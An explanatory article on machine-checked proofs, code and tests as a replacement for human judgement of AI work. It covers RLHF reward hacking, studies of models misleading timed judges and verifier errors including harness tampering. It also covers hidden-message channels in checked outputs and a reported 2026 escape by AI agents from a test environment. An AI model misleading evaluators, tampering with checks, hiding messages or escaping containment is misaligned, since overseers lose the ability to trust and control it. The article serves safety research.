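# Machine-checked proofs, code and tests in place of human-judged prose

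## From judged answers to checked artifacts

In machine checking, a program rather than a person decides whether an AI system's work is acceptable. A person writes or approves precise requirements for the work, and the system returns something the program can test against them, such as a proof, a piece of code or a final answer in a fixed format. Mathematicians and software engineers used such checks long before language models existed, and since late 2024 AI developers have also used them on a large scale to train models on mathematics and code. AI safety researchers are also interested in these checks because a fluent argument can persuade a person to approve a wrong answer but does not change the result of a calculation.

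### How approval becomes a reward

Machine checking partly replaces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that reward as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a method, developed with DeepMind, for learning the reward from human choices. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip closer to a backflip. Software fitted a reward function to those choices, trained the robot on it, and showed the person the pairs where its predictions were least certain. Training the backflip took about 900 bits of feedback and less than an hour of the person's time.

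For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally they let the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its scores rise. The reward model commonly assigns each response a number r, fitted so that

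P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict that A wins half the time, and a lead of 2 predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. Once the fit is done, nobody has to read each new response. That makes the method affordable, but it also means the language model is trained to maximize predicted approval, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective".

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that this pipeline treats as one: the reward the developers really want, such as the correctness of an answer; the rating that a person with limited time gives; and the score from the reward model that stands in for that person. Only the score enters training. If hurried readers overlook subtle mistakes and favour an assertive tone, a reward model fitted to their ratings will favour that tone too,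 and optimisation will produce more of it. On a hard question, sounding right can be an easier way to get a high score than being right. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure, and it requires no intention to deceive.

In 2017, OpenAI researchers were training a robot to grasp objects, but it instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. They could fix the problem only because somebody noticed it, and noticing is harder when the output is a five-paragraph argument or two hundred lines of code.

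### An experiment with timed judges

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people, using two tasks with known answers so that they could grade the judges as well as the models. In the first, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the QuALITY dataset. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset. The problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

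For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements on this task and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

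Thirty-five of the judges were people from the freelance site Upwork, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The other 10 were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges received higher pay for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. After RLHF, approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed, and the judges made more errors.

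| Setting in Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the change. On the reading task, the trained model fabricated more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which led the students to rely less on reading the code and more on testing it. Some of those programs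 passed every test the students wrote.

How far this carries over to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for question answering were not given the passage. The model being trained was given only the opening, and they estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were therefore poor at rewarding correct answers and the trained model was poor at producing them, so training could optimise little besides plausibility. When they reran the general-reward setting with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy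 stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so it is not certain which change had removed it.

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said truncation is common in popular training software, and withholding the passage imitated judges who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim but grant that people may disagree about where unintended deception begins.

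The critics did not repeat the human study, so their work does not undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers. It does weaken the inference that a competent RLHF pipeline would produce such a model, and it casts doubt on the size of the effect. The critics do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and there is separate evidence that it does. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the evaluators' top rating above 80%, and on a benchmark called Marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters until the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, and that listeners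 largely could not tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones.

In both sides' results, optimisation helped when the reward distinguished correct answers from merely convincing ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models improved at the task and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. The critics' repaired pipeline, whose reward model could compare an argument with the passage, also raised accuracy.

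### Specification, artifact, verifier

Machine checking is meant to build that ability into the reward, or into the acceptance of finished work, by changing what people judge. A person approves a specification, which states precisely what the output must satisfy. The system produces an artifact, an output that a program can check. That program, the verifier, compares the artifact with the specification and accepts or rejects it. Using the verdict as a training reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). People can also use the verdict outside training to decide whether to rely on an answer.

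Three kinds of artifact are common. The simplest is a final answer, which the verifier compares with a key. Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. The model may write as much working as it likes, but it must put its result in a marked box. The verifier extracts that result, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. It ignores the working, so eloquence doesn't affect the score, sound reasoning that ends in a slip gets 0, and a faulty derivation that happens to reach 77 gets 1.

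A verifier checks code by running it. In Lambert's example, a function should return the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests require it to return 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. Many different programs can pass, so nobody has to write the ideal solution in advance. However, a set of tests is only a partial specification, because it doesn't constrain the output for untested inputs.

A formal proof is an artifact in a language such as Lean, in which both the theorem and each step of its proof have an exact meaning. The verifier's small core program, called the kernel, checks every step by fixed rules. The specification is the formal statement of the theorem, which covers all the cases it mentions, even if there are infinitely many. An accept verdict is therefore stronger than a pass on three tests. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of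 verifier errors, points out that the kernel does not certify that the formal statement encodes the intended problem.

### A worked example: is 8051 composite?

A whole number is composite if it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Suppose a system claims that 8051 is composite and argues in prose that it lies just below 8100, the square of 90, in a range where fewer than one odd number in four is prime, and that it is divisible by 7. The argument sounds plausible, but the remark about primes, though true, doesn't prove anything about 8051, and the remark about 7 is false, since 7 × 1150 is 8050. The number is in fact composite, so a reader who accepts the argument is right, but only by luck. The same argument would sound just as plausible for 8053, which is prime.

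Now suppose the system returns 83 × 97 instead. Anyone can work this out as 8300 − 249 = 8051. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes a claim easy to check. Finding the factors takes more effort, since someone who tries the primes in order fails 22 times before reaching 83. The specification is "two whole numbers, each greater than 1, whose product is 8051", and the verifier only has to read two numbers, test that both exceed 1, multiply them and compare the result with 8051.

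A verifier can fail by accepting wrong work (a false positive) or rejecting correct work (a false negative), where the standard is the one its designer intended. Suppose a verifier checks that a number is composite by multiplying two proposed factors, but the programmer forgot to require that both exceed 1. It would accept 1 × 8053 as evidence that 8053 is composite, although 8053 is prime. Submitting 1 and the number itself works for every number, so a model trained against this verifier could learn to do that and stop factoring altogether. The model could not exploit a random hardware fault that approves one wrong pair in a billion in this way.

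A false negative occurs when the verifier rejects correct work. For example, a program that accepts only answers with the smaller factor first would reject 97 × 83. Gupta and Joshi give an example from real answer checking, in which a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects. The last column of the table above shows the false-positive rate for human judges.

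The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accept verdict to be reliable. For 83 × 97, it includes the code that reads the digits, the multiplication, the comparisons, the computer they run on, and the specification, which must name the number somebody asked about. A person who distrusts the computer can replace most of this by checking the factors by hand. The system that found the factors is outside the trusted base, along with its training and anything it wrote about its methods. For the prose defence, the trusted base includes the reader's skill at spotting a bad argument and, for every step the reader takes on faith, the system itself.

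### Where unearned approval can still arise

When people judge a specification instead of prose, an optimising system has fewer ways to obtain approval it has not earned, but four remain.

The specification may require less than its author intended. If the written requirement for factoring 8051 omits the words "each greater than 1", a verifier that applies it perfectly will still accept 1 × 8051. The programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues had this weakness. Its reward was already a machine check, but it used only two easy tests out of an average of 34. Persuasive writing could not affect the test results, yet training against those tests still produced incorrect programs that misled people.

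A bug can make the verifier depart from a sound specification, as with the forgotten comparison above. The harness is the software around the verifier that runs the artifact, collects the verdict and reports the score. If a system's code can alter the test files or the recorded result, it can be recorded as passing without having passed a correct check. Gupta and Joshi list such access as a source of error in RLVR, along with wrong answer keys, faulty answer extraction and defects in the checker.

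Their map covers only what happens up to the reward. Outside training, somebody reads the result, and can come to trust claims that weren't checked because they arrived with an artifact that was. For example, a system might factor 8051 as 83 × 97 and say that it found the factors by a new and much faster method. Multiplying them confirms that 8051 is composite but doesn't support the claim about the method, yet the reader sees both labelled "accepted".

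## How much influence a checked output still allows

Many different artifacts can often meet the same specification, and the system that does the work picks one, possibly for reasons unrelated to the task. Someone who distrusts the system therefore needs to know how much influence that choice allows, as well as whether the artifact is correct.

### Counting the acceptable outputs

If a verifier would accept any of K distinct outputs, a producer can assign a different message to each one and send a message by choosing which output to submit. It can distinguish at most K messages this way, because with more, at least two would share an output. Since b bits distinguish 2^b possibilities, the choice of output can carry up to log₂ K bits.

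If 1,024 programs would pass the check, the choice among them can carry up to 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. That is enough to pick one of 1,024 prearranged messages. A comment, which is a note in the source code that the computer ignores, can carry far more. Each byte can take 256 values, which is 8 bits, so an unrestricted 100-byte comment can carry 800 bits, enough for a sentence or two of English. Limiting the comment to the 95 printable ASCII characters still leaves about 657 bits.

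A recipient who sees only the verdict, accept or reject, receives at most one bit from the producer. The producer controls that bit only partly, because it can cause a rejection by submitting something invalid but cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

| What the recipient sees | Possibilities (K) | Most the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the primes below 20, in a fixed format | 1 | 0 bits |
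| Two factors of 8051, each above 1, in either order | 2 | 1 bit |
| A bare accept or reject verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 1,024 acceptable programs | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A free 100-byte comment | 2^800 | 800 bits |

Bits add up over repeated use. Ten programs, each chosen from 1,024 possible programs, can carry 100 bits in total, and 800 bare verdicts can carry as much as the comment.

These figures are upper limits, since a producer may know only a few of the K acceptable outputs. They also measure the producer's freedom of choice, not the harm it can do. If two programs would pass and one deletes the user's files, a single bit is enough to choose the harmful one, while 800 bits in a comment have no effect if nobody reads it.

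### Answers, proofs and programs

If a numerical answer has only one correct value, the producer has almost no choice. It can still fail on purpose, which gives it one bit of influence, and it may have some freedom in formatting. If the verifier ignores up to seven spaces after the number, the producer can write 77 in eight ways, which gives it 3 bits. The recipient can remove those 3 bits by storing the number instead of the text.

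A proof leaves its author much more room for influence. The author chooses the intermediate results, their names and often the order of the steps. If 20 pairs of steps could each go in either order, that choice alone allows 20 bits. Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010) observed that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might still encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving its author more influence. It also observed that software which passes on only the verdict limits the author to a single bit. However, the verdict has to come at a fixed time, because a recipient who can tell which second of a ten-minute window it arrived in could receive about 9 more bits. Christiano later withdrew the larger scheme he built around these observations, but neither observation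 depends on it.

Once the verifier has accepted a formal proof, the recipient can delete the proof and keep only the fact that the statement is provable. The theorem is still useful without its proof, because later proofs can cite the theorem in the same way whichever proof established it.

People have to keep and run a program for it to be useful, so any choices the specification left to its producer stay in use. The Fibonacci function from the previous section had to pass tests at n = 0, 1 and 10. If it returns 64-bit whole numbers, it could return any of 2^64 values at each of the eight inputs from 2 to 9 and still pass, which gives the producer 512 bits of choice at those inputs alone. A specification that fixed the output for every input would remove that choice, but the producer would still have some choice over running time, memory, files and network connections unless the specification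 covered them too.

An AI system can also influence readers through the names and comments in checked code. Ten variables, each with a name chosen from a list of 16, can encode 40 bits. None of this text affects the program's results, but a person or another AI system may read it when maintaining the code. A comment claiming that a safety check is unnecessary could persuade a maintainer to remove the check, much as a persuasive explanation could win approval for a poor specification.

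### Ways to narrow the choice, and what they cost

A specification can shrink K by requiring a canonical form, which is a single standard version of all equivalent outputs. For 8051, it can require the smaller factor first, which leaves only 83 × 97. Rejecting 97 × 83 is then not a false negative, because the order is part of the requirement. The number 5040 has 58 ordered pairs of factors that would pass, which is nearly 6 bits. Requiring the complete list of prime factors in ascending order leaves only 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7. The producer then has to factor the number completely, which can be much harder than finding one pair of factors, and the verifier has to check that every entry is prime.

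The recipient can also convert an accepted program to a standard form after the check. A formatting tool can fix the spacing and rename the variables v1, v2 and so on. This removes the 40 bits above, but the next programmer has to work out what v7 holds. Stripping the comments removes the 800 bits, along with any honest explanation of why the code works as it does. Somebody the recipient trusts can write new comments, but has to understand the program first. Behaviour is harder to standardise than text, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

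A specification can instead single out one solution, such as the shortest proof, with alphabetical order to break ties. This would bring K down to 1, but the verifier would have to confirm that nothing shorter exists. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Jonathan_Graehl pointed out that anyone who already has a proof can do this by testing every shorter string of symbols. He also called the method completely impractical beyond about 2^70 strings. A proof written in binary passes that limit at about 70 digits, and useful formal proofs are far longer. The recipient can accept a short proof that may not be the shortest, but then the producer has some choice again.

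The most severe restriction is to keep only the verdict, which teaches the reader nothing beyond the truth of the theorem. Another commenter on the essay, orthonormal, described what mathematicians would lose. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also made great progress on the modularity conjecture, a deeper statement that mathematicians proved in full a few years later. The search for a general solution to cubic equations led to complex numbers. The verdict is enough for someone who only needs to know whether an encryption method rests on a true theorem, but someone who wants to learn from a proof has to read it and accept the influence of the author's choices.

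### Has the difficulty only moved?

RolfAndreassen objected in the same discussion that Christiano had moved all the difficulty into the filter, the software between the system and its readers. If the system is much cleverer than the people who wrote the filter, those people need a reason to believe it cannot manipulate the filter too. The commenter jsteinhardt answered that the filter could be an automated proof checker, and jimrandomh added that checking proofs is very simple.

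The reply works because a checker is far simpler than a reader. A checker only applies fixed rules, and a programmer can read all of its code, whereas nobody can list all the ways a text might affect a reader's beliefs, worries and sympathies.

Another participant in the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* doubted that even this was possible, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By that theorem, any consistent formal system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The participant concluded that every checker must have inputs it cannot handle safely. Others replied that this confuses checking a proof with finding one. Gödel's result limits programs that search for proofs, whereas a checker receives a finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks a rule.

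Ordinary programming errors are a better reason for doubt. On jsteinhardt's revised estimate, very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, so a 300-line checker would have roughly a 3% chance of containing one. The estimate does not measure how easily an optimising system could find the error. Developers have also found bugs in widely used checkers, so jimrandomh went too far in claiming that bug-free ones already existed. Still, people can inspect a few hundred lines repeatedly, write a second checker independently and compare the results, but they cannot do anything similar with a reader's judgement.

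The reply applies only to the verdict, though. If the filter passes on the whole proof, a reader is again exposed to everything the author chose to put in it. In jimrandomh's words, the danger is correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, computer scientists built a practical system that relied on checkers being simple. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considered a computer that must run code from an untrusted source. Cryptography can establish who produced the code, but trusted people and their compilers also make mistakes. Necula instead has the producer send a proof that the code is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on code that users install in the most privileged part of an operating system, where a stray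 write to memory can damage everything else.

The recipient first publishes a safety policy, which defines the operations it allows and the conditions that hold when the code starts. In an example from Necula and Lee, the operating system keeps a table where each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code receives the address of its own entry. The code may read both the tag and the data, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero, and it may not access any other entry.

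The producer then writes the code, here seven machine instructions that add 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. A tool goes backwards through the instructions and collects the conditions under which each would be safe. The result is one logical statement that, in every starting state the policy allows, both words are readable, and the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. The producer proves this statement and sends the proof with the machine code.

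The recipient recomputes the logical statement from the code it received, so the producer cannot substitute a valid proof of an easier statement. The checker then tests whether the proof establishes the recomputed statement. If it does, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes without checking each memory access.

According to Necula, the recipient has to trust only the implementation of the simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. That policy includes the procedure that derives the logical statement to be proved, so the recipient must trust that procedure too. The recipient does not have to trust the producer, the compiler or the software that found the proof.

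The division of labour also makes checking simple and quick. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code and validated the proof for the table example in 1.4 milliseconds. They also wrote four packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network messages an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking their proofs took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long, and sometimes a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. Because the filters needed no safety checks while running, they were about ten times as fast as filters under the standard interpreter of the time. For the most complex way of locating a field in a message, the faster filter made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 messages, or a little over a second of traffic on the network they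 measured.

With proof-carrying code, the recipient can discard the proof after validating it but keeps the program, which may do anything the policy allows its producer to choose. Altering the code usually makes the check fail, because the proof no longer matches the statement that the recipient recomputes from the code. Altered code passes if it comes with a valid proof of its own new statement, and it is then safe in the sense the policy defines.

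The policy for the packet filters restricted memory access and guaranteed that each filter would finish, but placed no condition on the result. One filter was meant to accept all messages in the standard internet format, but a filter that dropped every message from a particular sender could have passed the same check. The policy also let each filter write to 16 bytes of scratch memory, enough to pass on 128 bits per message if any other software read that memory.

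The method would let a recipient close part of this gap by adding a condition on the filter's result. Someone would then have to define exactly which messages the filter should accept, and the producer would have to prove that the code follows that definition. A policy that specifies more of the program's behaviour gives the producer more to prove, and Necula and Lee already regarded generating safety proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

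## Which tasks a machine can check

Packet filters suited proof-carrying code because showing that they were safe met three conditions. Many other tasks fail at least one of them.

### Three conditions

A machine can check a task only if the goal is precise enough for a program to test whether an output meets it. A program can check "Sort this list" because it means the output contains exactly the items of the input and no item is smaller than the one before it. "Design a fair tax system" is not precise enough, because people who agree on every fact about a tax can still disagree about whether it is fair.

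The check also has to take much less effort than the work, or the recipient gains little by delegating. Suppose an organiser must fit 100 talks into 10 time slots, with a list of pairs that must not coincide. There are 10^100 possible timetables, and nobody knows a method that finds a valid one quickly in every case. Checking a finished timetable takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of talks.

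Finally, passing the check has to guarantee success. Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8051, which proves that 8051 is composite, but a program can pass three tests and still fail on a fourth input.

| Task | Is the goal precise? | Is checking cheaper than the work? | Does a pass imply success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certifying results: proofs, factorisations, satisfying assignments such as the timetable | Yes | Usually, by a large factor | Yes, for the claim as stated |
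| Code with a complete formal specification | Yes, once somebody has written it | Yes, if a proof comes with the code | Yes, for everything the specification covers |
| Code with tests | Only for the tested inputs | Yes | No, other inputs may fail |
| Optimisation against a measured score | The score is, but its purpose may not be | Usually, unless measuring needs a slow experiment | It confirms the score, but not that the score is the best possible |
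| Questions with a known answer key | Yes | Yes, once somebody has the answer | Yes for the answer, if the key is right, but not for the reasoning |
| Forecasts that resolve later | Yes, if the question says how to decide the outcome | Yes, but only after the event | Only over many forecasts |
| Advice, policy and taste | Rarely | Often not | No, people disagree about what success is |

A score can show that one solution beats another on the chosen measure without showing that it is the best possible. If a delivery firm wants a short route through 50 towns, adding up the distances confirms that a proposed route is 2,000 km long and beats the firm's present route of 2,100 km. This doesn't rule out a route of 1,900 km, and it leaves out road tolls unless somebody includes them in the score.

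A machine can check forecasts in bulk. A single event that fails to happen does not refute a forecast of 70%, but a scoring rule can reward accuracy over many questions. One common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. Eloquence does not affect the score, but a ten-year forecast can't be scored until the ten years have passed, which is too late for anyone who needs to act on it now.

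### Certificates and answer keys

An answer key covers only problems whose answers are already known. For example, a person or program must work out the sum of the primes below 20 before a key can list it as 77. A key can therefore be used to train or test a system on solved problems, in the hope that its skill carries over to unsolved ones, but it cannot be used to check the system's answer to an unsolved problem.

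A certificate lets a machine check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Anyone can check a new factorization of a number by multiplying the proposed factors, and Lean's kernel can check a proof of a conjecture that was open the day before. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, which had worked on about 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, which a machine can check even for new theorems that no answer key covers.

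Some short-answer questions can also be checked without an answer key. Substituting x = 3 into x³ + x = 30 gives 27 + 3 = 30, so 3 is a solution. Proving that it is the only real solution takes a separate argument that rules out every other number, for instance that x³ + x always increases with x and so can equal 30 only once.

### One witness or every case

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply this difference to AI systems that search for proofs and for security flaws. They start from a relation R(a, w) that a program can decide in finitely many steps, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. A Σ1 (sigma-one) statement is true if R(a, w) holds for at least one w, so finding one such w, called a witness, proves it. A Π1 (pi-one) statement is true if R(a, w) holds for every w. When there are infinitely many candidates, checking them one by one can't prove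 the statement, so it needs a separate proof.

"This theorem has a proof" and "this program has an exploit" are both Σ1 statements. The proof is the witness for the first, and the exploit is the witness for the second. An exploit is an input that makes the program do something its specification forbids, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on that input for the required number of steps. "This program has no exploit" is a Π1 statement, because it covers every input and every length of run.

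Kang and Kim illustrate the contrast with two events. In July 2026, agents built on an OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The mathematical manuscripts followed three months later. In both cases a model proposed candidates and a machine tested them, by running attack code against its target or checking proofs in Lean. The attackers and the mathematicians each needed one candidate that worked, while the people who relied on the test environment needed every escape attempt to fail. OpenAI had tested that environment, but the agents chained together several previously unknown flaws.

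An unsuccessful search also has different consequences in mathematics and security. A mathematician who finds no proof loses the effort spent searching, but nobody concludes that the conjecture is unprovable. A security team that finds no exploit, however, is likely to put the system into use.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and rises by 2 at each step, and the requirement is that it never shows 7. Watching a million steps doesn't establish what the later ones will do. The usual proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the number is even. The counter starts at 0, which is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so it never shows 7, which is odd. Proofs about real software also use an invariant that each instruction must preserve, so nobody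 has to follow every possible run.

### What a better searcher can change

Kang and Kim prove that no model, however capable, can make these searches conclusive. A model's failure to find an exploit would not establish that none exists, because a better proposer, their term for whatever suggests candidates, cannot change which questions the checker can settle.

For each problem, the proposer suggests candidate witnesses, up to a limit that a program can compute from the problem. The system answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the check and "no" if they all fail. Every "yes" is correct, because the checker has confirmed a witness. But if no algorithm can decide, for every problem, whether it has a witness, the system answers "no" to infinitely many problems that do have one.

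To prove this, suppose the system made only finitely many of these mistakes. A programmer could list the affected problems in a table and write a program that answers "yes" for those and gives the system's answer for the rest. This program would always be right, so it would decide Y, which contradicts the assumption.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim derive from this that, under mild conditions on what counts as a violation, no algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. This holds even with an unlimited search budget. A search that eventually tries every candidate will find a witness if one exists, but will run forever if none does. While it is still running, an observer can't tell which is the case.

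The proposition is less informative about practice than it sounds. It applies equally to a program that tries strings in alphabetical order and to a model that can prove nearly every theorem anybody cares about. The "infinitely many" mistakes may all concern programs far too long for anyone to write. The result also concerns a single procedure for all programs, and as Kang and Kim point out, it does not rule out proving a particular program safe.

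The theorem doesn't strictly apply to physical computers, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and in principle somebody could check them all. Kang and Kim set this aside because n runs into the billions, but the obstacle is then the amount of computation required, which better proposers reduce. Proposers can look for proofs of safety as well as for exploits. "A proof that this program is safe exists" is a Σ1 statement, and a witness for it establishes the Π1 claim that the security team needs.

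Kang and Kim also define assurance as all or nothing, so a statement is assured only if somebody has a derivation of it. An engineer can still reasonably place more trust in software that skilled attackers have probed for a year than in software released yesterday. The July breach is a good reason not to mistake that trust for proof, but the proposition does not show that the probing was worthless.

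### How often models can write proved code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models can write a program together with a proof that it is correct, using 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model generally has to write more of it out. The problem sets also differed, so the gaps may not come from the languages alone.

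On the easier task of completing the verification of existing Dafny programs, models' success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The benchmark dates from September 2025, well before the model that wrote the October 2026 manuscripts, so its figures probably understate what the best current systems can do.

They do not, however, measure how much of the world's software could be verified this way. The models received finished specifications for fairly small programs. For an operating system or a web browser, somebody would first have to write down what millions of lines of code should do. The small operating system kernel seL4 has a complete formal proof, but it took specialists years to produce.

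### Proofs about the physical world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code from packet filters to nearly every technology that a powerful AI system could misuse. They argue that an AI system cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes, and that a simple program can check its proofs. They cite as an example a 300-line verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Under their proposal, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code with proofs attached, and powerful hardware would run only code that came with a proof that it complies with agreed rules.

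They don't expect most deployed systems to be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, software would extract what a network had learned. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example. A program examined a trained network and produced Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. A proof in Dafny then established that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The abilities of a modern language model are far more complex than addition, and nobody has shown that the method works for them.

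*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of such proposals. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a certificate that the system will meet the specification according to the world model. Necula and Lee's packet filters had all three parts: a description of what each machine instruction does to memory, a safety policy and a proof checker. Their world model was easy to write because engineers design processors to behave as described.

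Other world models would be much harder to write. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines for making DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a formal model of what it does inside a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares such a demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that the role of much human RNA is still unknown. Even complete laws of biology would not be enough, because a prediction also needs accurate data about the particular body, which nobody could collect in sufficient detail.

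The same gap exists in computing, though it is narrower. The agents that escaped in July 2026 got out through a package registry, a service that supplies software components. The people who validated the environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim observe that even if OpenAI had held a valid proof that nothing could escape from the environment as modelled, the agents would still have escaped.

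One answer is to prove a more modest claim, for example that the software in a DNA-making machine will produce only sequences from an approved list. That claim is mostly about code, and it would hold against a very capable adversary as long as the hardware followed its description. Experts would still have to decide by experiment which sequences belong on the list. Another answer is to put probabilities into the world model, so that the certificate gives an upper limit on the chance of harm, though that limit is only as reliable as the probabilities.

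Tegmark and Omohundro also list goals that need no biology, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. They consider this "quite easy" to specify. Such a rule would exclude a large class of software flaws, but it would still admit an intruder who tricks an employee into giving up a password, because that intruder has valid credentials.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace other work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that a developer who built only verified tools could not compete with developers of generally capable AI.

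### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has a £59m programme, *Safeguarded AI*, that set out to produce quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. The programme's Technical Area 1 covers a language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. Technical Area 2 was to supply the machine learning. In June 2025 ARIA invited bids from teams to lead the second phase of Technical Area 2, a contract that DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists at £18m.

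ARIA cancelled that phase shortly before applications closed. In an explanation published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme director said he would probably have selected no team. After watching four or five successive frontier models improve, he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without a dedicated research effort. ARIA expanded Technical Area 1 instead.

Nora Ammann has since replaced David Dalrymple, known as davidad, as the programme's leader. ARIA says the programme is moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is giving £22m to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further funding round opened on 4 September 2026, with decisions due on 30 November.

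ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase because it expected AI to become good at proofs sooner than planned. But the new projects concern chips and code, where a world model is easiest to write, so their results will provide little evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate one for a hospital or a city.

### Philosophy as theorems

Machines can also check answers to some philosophical questions, once a philosopher has turned the questions into theorems. One example is Amartya Sen's 1970 result about liberalism. Suppose that either Ann reads a certain book, Ben reads it, or nobody does. Ann disapproves of the book and would most like nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to have to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

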